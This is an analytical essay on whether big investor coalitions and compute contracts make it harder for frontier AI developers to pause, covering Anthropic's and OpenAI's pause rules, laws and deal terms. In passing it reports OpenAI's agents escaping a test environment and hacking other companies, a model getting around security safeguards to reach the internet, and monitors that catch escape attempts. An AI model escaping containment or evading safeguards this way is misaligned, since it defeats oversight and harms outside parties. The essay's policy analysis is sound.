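# How large investor coalitions make it harder to pause or cancel frontier AI projects

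## The argument that large investor coalitions make a pause harder

The Stargate Project is a company that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded with three partners to build data centres for artificial intelligence in the United States. OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced it on 21 January 2025. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), they stated an intention to invest $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it "immediately". The other two partners putting in equity were the software and cloud company Oracle and MGX, an investment fund of the United Arab Emirates according to S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025). SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. The chipmaker Nvidia, the chip designer Arm and Microsoft, which already rented computing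 to OpenAI, joined as technology partners. President Trump presented the plan at the White House beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, as Nolan (2025) reported in *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*

A project meant to serve one developer involved a foreign state's fund, several chip and cloud companies and an American president from its first day. Investor coalition here means all the parties whose money, contracts or political standing depend on a project continuing, including shareholders, suppliers, lenders and governments.

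Coalitions of this size matter for safety because they may affect whether developers keep their safety promises. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. They publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Some frameworks have included a conditional pause, a promise to stop training or releasing models under a stated condition, for example if safeguards are not ready. Such a promise may become very expensive to keep once hundreds of billions of dollars depend on the work continuing, and some critics of the industry think the money already committed makes developers less likely to keep it.

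### Four things that can stop

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, and a training run sets them. Software feeds the model huge quantities of text and other data, repeatedly measuring the error in its output and adjusting the numbers to reduce it. This takes so much arithmetic that developers run tens of thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. More computing has generally produced more capable models, so each generation has tended to need a larger cluster than the last.

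Besides training, developers use the chips for experiments and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer customers' requests. In an interview that R&D World quoted in June 2026, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei called training and inference together "a really big upfront cost". R&D World also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $7.6 trillion in AI capital spending from 2026 to 2031. All of this computing depends on one narrow supply chain. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that this gives anyone who wants to restrain AI a place to apply pressure, but it also ties developers closely to the few companies that control the supply. To secure their share, developers sign compute commitments, which are agreements to buy or lease computing capacity in future years, often before they know which models they will train on it.

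"Pausing AI" can mean at least four things. A developer can stop a training run, hold back the release of a trained model, or stop its own staff and systems from using that model. A developer, cloud company or lender can also stop the construction of a data centre. Restricting internal use matters more than it once did. By June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so a model that never reaches a customer can still help to build its successor.

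Stopping the use of existing AI models need not stop the development of new ones, or vice versa. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using two of the company's models, and Anthropic suspended both worldwide. The order did not restrict the building of new models, a distinction that *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from the same month, strongly emphasizes. A month later, OpenAI paused its own model training, as Axios reported, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Such a pause does not in itself take any product away from customers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, wants companies to keep their computing power away from model improvement, according to Mills (2026) in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*.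 Under that proposal, data centres could still earn money by running existing models.

Who is hurt depends on what is stopped. Halting data centre construction hurts the companies that sell the chips, build the sites or lend against them. Holding back a release costs the developer revenue it was about to earn. Stopping a training run puts next year's sales at risk, but not today's. A coalition might accept one of these and fight another, so evidence about data centres does not show how it would respond to stopping a training run.

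### The four premises

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* comes closest to a full statement of the case against large coalitions, though Anthropic is its only subject. In general form the argument has four premises:

1. Commitments that are hard to leave bind the parties to the project.
2. These commitments raise the cost of pausing.
3. Those who would bear the cost can influence the decision.
4. The rules for pausing leave room for that influence.

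If all four premises hold, conditional pauses become less likely. Developers will be slower to promise them, slower to declare that the conditions for one have been met, and quicker to abandon one that has begun. Because the conclusion is about likelihood, a single pause or refusal to pause doesn't settle whether it is true. The argument also needs every premise, since a company with large debts could still pause easily if its creditors had no say.

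Headline figures are poor evidence that commitments are hard to leave. The $500 billion for Stargate was an intention, and the partners were still finalising "definitive agreements" when they announced it. Anthropic's position in late 2026 is a better example. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public, shows it owes billions for computing while its customers can leave at any time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion the company had on hand. Lock-in occurs when earlier decisions make stopping or changing course much more costly than it was at the start. Whether Anthropic's commitments amount to lock-in depends on their terms, since some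 contracts let a buyer cancel or resell.

Pausing has two costs. The first is the computing bill, which may fall due whether or not the developer trains anything. A paused developer can still use the chips to serve customers, so it need not lose the whole bill. The second is the loss to investors, who have already paid for growth. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites an estimate by the data firm PitchBook that Anthropic's valuation makes sense only if its 2030 revenue is between $345 billion and $450 billion. On those numbers, a pause would damage the investment even if every bill were paid. A share listing adds to the pressure, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have taken that seriously. In September 2026 he said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's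 most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. This gives some support to the claim that a listing adds pressure, but it is also a case of a developer turning down money.

Members of a coalition can influence a decision to pause without holding votes. A supplier can decline to extend the next contract, and an investor can stay out of the next funding round. Votes may be the weakest channel at Anthropic, because the founders hold a special share that, in Mowshowitz's reading, will let them largely run the company indefinitely. Employees can also influence the decision. The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* discusses staff whom a pause could leave without a role, and suggests remedies including advance notice and paid time off. Politicians also have a stake in a project once they have publicly backed it. Mills reported that Trump, who had presented Stargate, wrote "Whoever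 wins AI, WINS!" in September 2026 while again refusing to slow the industry.

However, a party with influence could use it for or against a pause. The US order of June 2026 followed a report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon's chief executive took to the White House. Amazon was Anthropic's largest investor, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, so a leading member of the coalition helped to bring about a stop. The order stopped the use of models already built, which may be the kind of stop that a cloud company with its own products minds least.

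Developers' real frameworks have left them more discretion over pausing than *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal from AI governance researchers, would allow. Under that proposal, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a test finds one, that developer pauses training, the others pause too, all of them stop related research, and nobody resumes until certain safety thresholds are reached. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, required a pause only "implicitly" and let the company revise its commitments if other developers would not match them. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it was impossible to build AI safely. That condition includes no test and no outside judge, so a pause would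 depend on who decides whether it has been met. In the same essay Amodei proposes laws on testing, auditing and the pace of development, which would take some of that discretion away from companies, including Anthropic.

### The rival explanation: competition

Developers usually give another reason for not stopping alone. They say their competitors would overtake them. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. According to Axios, the signatories said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer,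 also cited competition when he defended the end of the company's pause commitment.

The worry is moral as well as commercial, because if only the cautious stop, the least cautious end up in front. The essay *We're not ready* raised the same danger about badly designed regulation. Amodei made coordination central to the first essay in the series, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead.

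Competition and financial commitments could each explain the most common case, in which a lone developer refuses to pause, but they predict different behaviour in other cases. If competition is the whole explanation, investors should put up little resistance to an industry-wide pause that everyone could verify, because nobody would lose ground. A developer far ahead of its rivals should also pause readily, however much it owes. If commitments matter in their own right, resistance should continue even when everyone stops together, and much of it should come from parties that do not compete to build the best model, such as chipmakers, builders and lenders. Developers with the same rivals should also behave differently depending on their finances. A company that can pay for data centres out of existing profits, as Google's parent Alphabet can to a greater degree than OpenAI, should find a pause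 easier than one that relies on outside capital.

The market reaction in September 2026 was a rough test of this argument. Within nine hours of Amodei's essay, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed a slower pace. When stock markets reopened on Monday 14 September, Nvidia closed 3.3% down and its rival AMD 4% down, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, the financial lead in Stargate, fell 10% in Tokyo, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). Yet some of the biggest spenders on data centres gained. By late morning in New York, Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg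 that these companies gained because they could stop building if progress slowed and "just digest what they have", so that profits would keep rising while spending fell.

Neither explanation fully fits these results. If only rivalry were at stake, a slowdown for everybody should not have cost SoftBank a tenth of its value. But if everyone with money in AI loses from a pause, as a simple coalition account holds, Microsoft and Alphabet should not have gained, since both partner with leading developers and invest in Anthropic. The split seems to be between companies that sell the build-out and companies that pay for it.

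I would not lean on one day's prices very hard.

Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel the same morning and the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, both of which push shares down for reasons unrelated to AI. Luria pointed out that no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training. Some of Meta's gain may reflect competition, since the analyst Dan Ives argued that a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic would give other developers time to catch up. A falling share price also shows who expects to lose, but not whether they would try to prevent a pause. At least one supplier openly opposed a pause that month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called for AI development "as fast as we can", in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*.

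Financial commitments and rivalry also reinforce each other. Developers have to earn a profit on what they have spent, which according to Mills requires outpacing competitors, so large commitments make falling behind more dangerous. Rivalry in turn pushes developers to sign contracts for more computing power. Both pressures appear in Anthropic's S-1. Mowshowitz reads it as Anthropic ruling out slowing down alone and telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI comes to build its own successors.

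This makes the history of broken or weakened promises hard to interpret. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it loosened its framework, rising from about $4 billion when it published the first version in September 2023 to $380 billion when it removed the pause commitment. That pattern fits the coalition argument, but it fits the competition argument about as well, because Anthropic's competitors also grew stronger over those years. A developer that loosened its rules while its rivals were not advancing, or kept them while its debts grew, would be a more informative case.

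## What developers have promised about pausing, and the pauses they have made

An investor coalition can sway a decision to pause only if the developer's own rules leave the decision open. That depends on how the rules specify which event triggers a pause, who decides whether it has happened, what has to stop, and how the company can change the rules. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has put each later version online.

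### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic's 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a stated capability level, for example by being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards ready. If the safeguards were not ready, it could comply only by pausing. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. Levels 2 and 3 had detailed requirements, but Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left level 4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about models that capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summed up the 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

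In the 2023 text, Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances to allow for a pause in training, and to keep supplying its partners during a pause with the models they already had. This matters to the coalition argument because a company that budgets for a pause will avoid contracts that would ruin it if it paused. Version 2, from October 2024, contained a weaker promise, to prepare internal procedures for pausing training. By late 2026 Anthropic had signed compute commitments worth six times its cash. A company that still held to the 2023 wording would have found it hard to sign these unless it was confident of using the capacity for something other than training.

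Anthropic also widened its exception for competitors. Under the 2023 text, it might substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor heading for a global catastrophe. Version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would add little to a danger that already existed. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Neither version had a similar exception for financial strain.

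Anthropic also made two smaller edits to its rules just as a requirement was becoming inconvenient. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of capability tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. On 14 May 2025 it changed a footnote so that level 3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Later that month it activated level 3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic called the footnote change a minor revision, and neither edit is evidence of investor influence. Both show that Anthropic could change its own rules before they became burdensome.

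The policy also worked as intended at least once. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards even though it could not establish whether its newest models had passed the threshold for biological weapons. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked.

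Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The old requirement to have safeguards ready before training further moved, in effect, to the recommendations. In its place Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. According to Time magazine, Anthropic retained one narrow promise to delay development if its leaders judged both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

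Readers asked whether the new text still let Anthropic pause. Version 3.1, from April 2026, clarified that the company could still pause development whenever it saw fit, even where the policy did not require it. This clause gives investor coalitions no reason for concern, since any company has that freedom. Later versions gave the company's trust a say over outside reviewers and revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has the same structure as version 3.0, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

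### Why Anthropic gave up the commitment

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so other developers and governments were not going to join in when Anthropic reached a threshold. Third, one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

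The third reason has the largest consequences. If a developer cannot achieve the required safeguards, its promise not to train without them becomes a promise to stop indefinitely. Anthropic considered defining level 4 and level 5 so loosely that it could comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote *We're not ready* and now works at Anthropic, defended the change with two arguments. The first was the familiar worry about less careful competitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic raised this worry again in June 2026, while conceding that one company could pause more easily than many. Karnofsky also argued that a company has less reason to be honest about whether a model has reached a threshold if declaring it would force the company to take very costly steps.

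Anthropic's explanation does not mention any investor, lender or contract. That is only weak evidence that none mattered, since a company raising money has little to gain from saying they did. Anthropic did mention cost, writing that it had met level 3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" and that this might not remain true at higher levels. Karnofsky's argument about honesty also depends on cost, whoever bears it. It fits the coalition argument rather well, because the more a pause would cost, the stronger the temptation to find that the conditions for pausing have not been met. If that is right, one remedy is to remove the costly consequence, as Anthropic did. Another is to have someone who does not bear the cost make the judgement.

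GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, narrowly favoured the rewrite in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, and it valued the transparency of the new reports. But the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and GovAI worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It left open whether the update would do more good than harm.

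*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its S-1 on 10 November 2026 to state that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. The company based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Version 2.2 of the policy required safeguards at the nearest equivalent threshold, a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, but meeting the threshold in version 3.4 did not automatically trigger a pause.

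Anthropic declared a threshold early once doing so had little downside, as Karnofsky would predict. Securities law may explain the declaration equally well. A company that leaves a material risk out of its prospectus can face lawsuits from its new shareholders. If that was the reason, investors pushed Anthropic to be more candid.

### The rules at other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including all three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement brokered by the British and South Korean governments. The table compares the three developers' pause rules, using the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the 2024 and 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

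| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | How the rule can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 | A model reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | Training and release | The board approves changes after consulting the company's trust |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No automatic trigger | Anthropic's leaders | Whatever they choose | Anthropic revises the text and logs each change |
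| OpenAI | A model reaches "Critical" capability before OpenAI has set safeguards for that level | OpenAI's leaders, on advice from an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | Further development (at the lower "High" level, only release) | OpenAI revises the text, and may relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Tests suggest that a model may reach a critical level before safeguards are ready | Google's internal councils | Release or development, unless Google adds other precautions | Google revises the text; its adoption may depend on what other developers do |
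| Seoul commitments | A developer cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | Each developer | Development and release | Each developer sets its own thresholds |

In every row of the table, the developer decides whether the trigger has occurred and can rewrite the rule. All three companies openly cite competition in their texts as a reason for relaxing safeguards, but none cites debts, contracts or shareholders. This only slightly favours the rival explanation, because a company can cite less careful competitors in a safety policy but cannot cite its lenders' objections.

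The Seoul commitments have the strongest wording. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. There is no penalty for breaking the promise, and a developer can keep it by setting high thresholds. Anthropic signed the commitments in 2024, but version 3.0 of its own policy is in some tension with them. The industry-wide promise evidently did not make the company confident enough that others would stop too.

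### What the law requires

Few laws come close to requiring developers to pause. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It sets no level of capability or risk at which a developer must stop. It adds a little legal weight to a company's promises, because a developer that ignores its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can amend the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The penalty is also trivial compared with the money committed to frontier AI projects, and because it depends on what the framework says, company lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

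New York's legislature came closer to a ban in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Governor Kathy Hochul accepted instead follows California's approach of publication and reporting. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a pause rule. Signatories agree to keep developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, but the European Commission, which enforces the underlying AI Act, can challenge the result. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,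 whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The Commission can use these powers more easily against products than against training.

### Releases that developers held back

Developers have nonetheless stopped some projects and releases, and most of the examples are from 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It declined to put the model on general sale. Amodei later called the model perhaps the most emblematic example of what had made AI's power and risks undeniable.

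Anthropic instead gave access to a limited group, which it called Project Glasswing, so that members could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. The group included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which also supply Anthropic with chips or computing, or have invested in it. The coalition members best placed to complain about a withheld model were therefore among the first to receive it. Their silence is weak evidence of how they would react to a pause that gave them no access.

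Anthropic held Mythos back as a matter of ordinary management judgement, which a company can exercise with or without a policy. When it announced the model, the company said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. The restraint was temporary, and by November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2.

The US government imposed the other notable interruption to sales. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's best models were off the market for twenty days after the government's June order on foreign users, and that the government then restricted access to OpenAI's as well. The twenty-day stop must have cost Anthropic revenue, but it still listed its shares in November, so even a company with very large commitments could survive a short stop in sales.

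### OpenAI's halt to its own training

OpenAI's halt in the summer of 2026, which followed the July break-out by its AI agents, is the most complete case of a developer stopping training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each run to decide whether it could restart. It also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

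OpenAI continued product work, most deployment and most research during the pause, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. It was still the first time the company had paused any part of development for safety reasons, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

The halt overlapped with a trigger in OpenAI's own framework. On 7 August the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack. Forlini reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point while it worked out further safeguards. Some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met a stricter security standard, while a significant number of other tasks waited until staff had moved them there. OpenAI wrote that standard itself, and in the same post announced that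 it would revise the framework. The framework seems to have helped bring about a real stop, but it let the company decide how much work to stop and when to resume.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring also has a continuing computing requirement, equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers. None of this approaches the scale of the industry's compute commitments. Most of the capacity OpenAI was paying for probably stayed in use.

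Neither OpenAI's post nor Forlini's report mentions a reaction from any supplier, lender or shareholder. They may not have objected, or they may have objected privately. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that pausing brings a competitive disadvantage, but it was not visible for long. By 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a released OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, second in the world.

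By the end of the summer, OpenAI had one rule that leaves much less discretion. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour in a training run or test. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. The trigger is specific, and the teams are expected to stop when in doubt, whereas the company-wide frameworks usually leave room to continue. Anthropic built a similar tool, which blocks an apparent escape attempt and ends the task before alerting a human, according to Fortune (2026). Rules like these are easy to accept because each stop affects one run for a short time, and companies don't have to consult investors about a single run.

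Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing that same month, while Anthropic was pursuing one at a valuation of $2 trillion. If a listing makes pausing harder, Anthropic should have been less willing to pause than OpenAI.

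### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November, within weeks of its shares starting to trade, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of a training run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

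Anthropic had by then made other changes that could slow its model development. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, which delayed some launches (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). More than 100 employees, including several of the most senior people building its models, were moving to alignment, security and safeguards. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving later models.

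Anthropic's pause is, on its face, the strongest evidence so far against the coalition argument. The company had new shareholders to please and compute commitments to meet. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Either investors did not expect the delay to hurt profits, or they welcomed something else, such as the prospect of regulation that would also bind Anthropic's rivals. One morning's trading is not enough to tell which, but it does make it hard to argue that shareholders punish every pause.

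The delay may also have been too small to worry anyone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated its effect using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. The median estimate was that the six-week delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue, though Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day waiting period while AI took over more and more of its research, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but it is plausible that the waiting period has the larger effect. Postponing one large run leaves the chips free for experiments, while a waiting period keeps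 the best model out of the research that produces the next one.

Amodei argues that Anthropic's record should count in its favour, writing that the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a more mixed verdict, that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Competition may explain part of this pattern. Three weeks after releasing a model that set a record on a leading index of AI capabilities, Anthropic delayed its next run, at a time when losing six weeks would hurt it least.

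Customers may be less patient than shareholders. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some startups that build on the two companies' models grew uneasy after the September pledges. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension of several months would cost far more than anything either company has given up so far, because by then competitors could have newer models to tempt Anthropic's customers away.

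## Who has committed what to whom

In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. People still quote that figure, but it included letters of intent as well as signed contracts, and OpenAI has since given investors several other numbers. The case against large coalitions rests on the claim that the parties would find it hard to get out of their commitments, so the terms of each deal matter more than the total.

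### Kinds of commitment, from loosest to firmest

A press announcement, such as the one of $500 billion for Stargate, states an intention but binds nobody. A letter of intent is slightly firmer because it records the deal the parties mean to make, but usually neither has to complete it. In September 2025 Nvidia signed one with OpenAI to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. Five months later, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia.

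SB Energy, a SoftBank company that is developing data centres for OpenAI, gave OpenAI warrants (rights to acquire SB Energy shares) in return for becoming its tenant. The warrants bind only SB Energy, since OpenAI can choose not to use them. They were worth about $5.5 billion at the end of June, according to *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证* (李, 2026), which is based on a draft prospectus. OpenAI gains the shares in steps as SB Energy's market value rises after a stock market listing.

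Some investors' commitments to Anthropic depend partly on its growth. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $15 billion more in instalments of $5 billion, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a milestone for computing capacity (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion on request until December 2030, but can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. If Anthropic slowed down and missed these targets, it could lose or have to wait for money it had counted on.

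Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, under contracts that extend into 2029. According to Zinner, neither company can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027, but after that either can leave on 90 days' written notice. Anthropic's bill should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. If it gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion. SpaceXAI could withdraw the capacity on the same notice.

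A take-or-pay contract has no such exit, because the buyer owes the money whether or not it uses what it has bought. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of $276.2 billion in minimum spending of this kind. If it spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, with some exceptions. It can end the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, though it can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft never delivers. The suppliers collect the money only as they deliver the capacity.

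Some of Anthropic's power and data centre arrangements are take-or-pay for 20 years and pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic's chip leases with the chip designer Broadcom last five years, so Anthropic will be paying for power through several generations of chips.

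A short lease can still be expensive to leave. In October 2025 Meta moved Hyperion, its huge data centre project in Louisiana, into a joint venture in which funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80%. Meta rents the whole site back on leases that initially last four years. Under a residual-value guarantee, Meta must pay the venture a capped sum if it leaves during the first 16 years and the buildings have lost too much value. Investors accept a short lease because of this guarantee.

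Debt is the firmest commitment, since the borrower must repay on fixed dates whatever happens to the project. The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own and borrow for one project, which keeps the debt off the main company's balance sheet. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported off-balance-sheet chip lease of about $36 billion for Anthropic. In such a deal, the vehicle borrows money to buy the chips, leases them to the developer, and repays the lenders from the rent. The developer is obliged only to meet the terms of the lease.

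A project can commit some members much more firmly than others. A developer may have a fairly loose contract while a company behind it has borrowed heavily, relying on that contract. SpaceXAI may be in this position, since Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which costs SpaceXAI would still have to cover if Anthropic cancelled.

### OpenAI and the companies that build for it

The newsletter AIStockWire tracks signed contracts for AI computing. Its *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion in contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, counting each at its full stated value even where that is a maximum. The next largest buyer, Microsoft, has signed for $70.9 billion. The table lists the main contracts.

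| Buyer and supplier | Amount | Known way out for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Oracle | About $300 billion | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI and Amazon | About $138 billion | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI and CoreWeave, Cerebras | $42.4 billion together | OpenAI can cancel part |
| Anthropic and Google | At least $121.3 billion to 2033 | Serious breach by Google |
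| Anthropic and Amazon | At least $110 billion to 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion to 2033 | Serious breach, or capacity not delivered |
| Anthropic and SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

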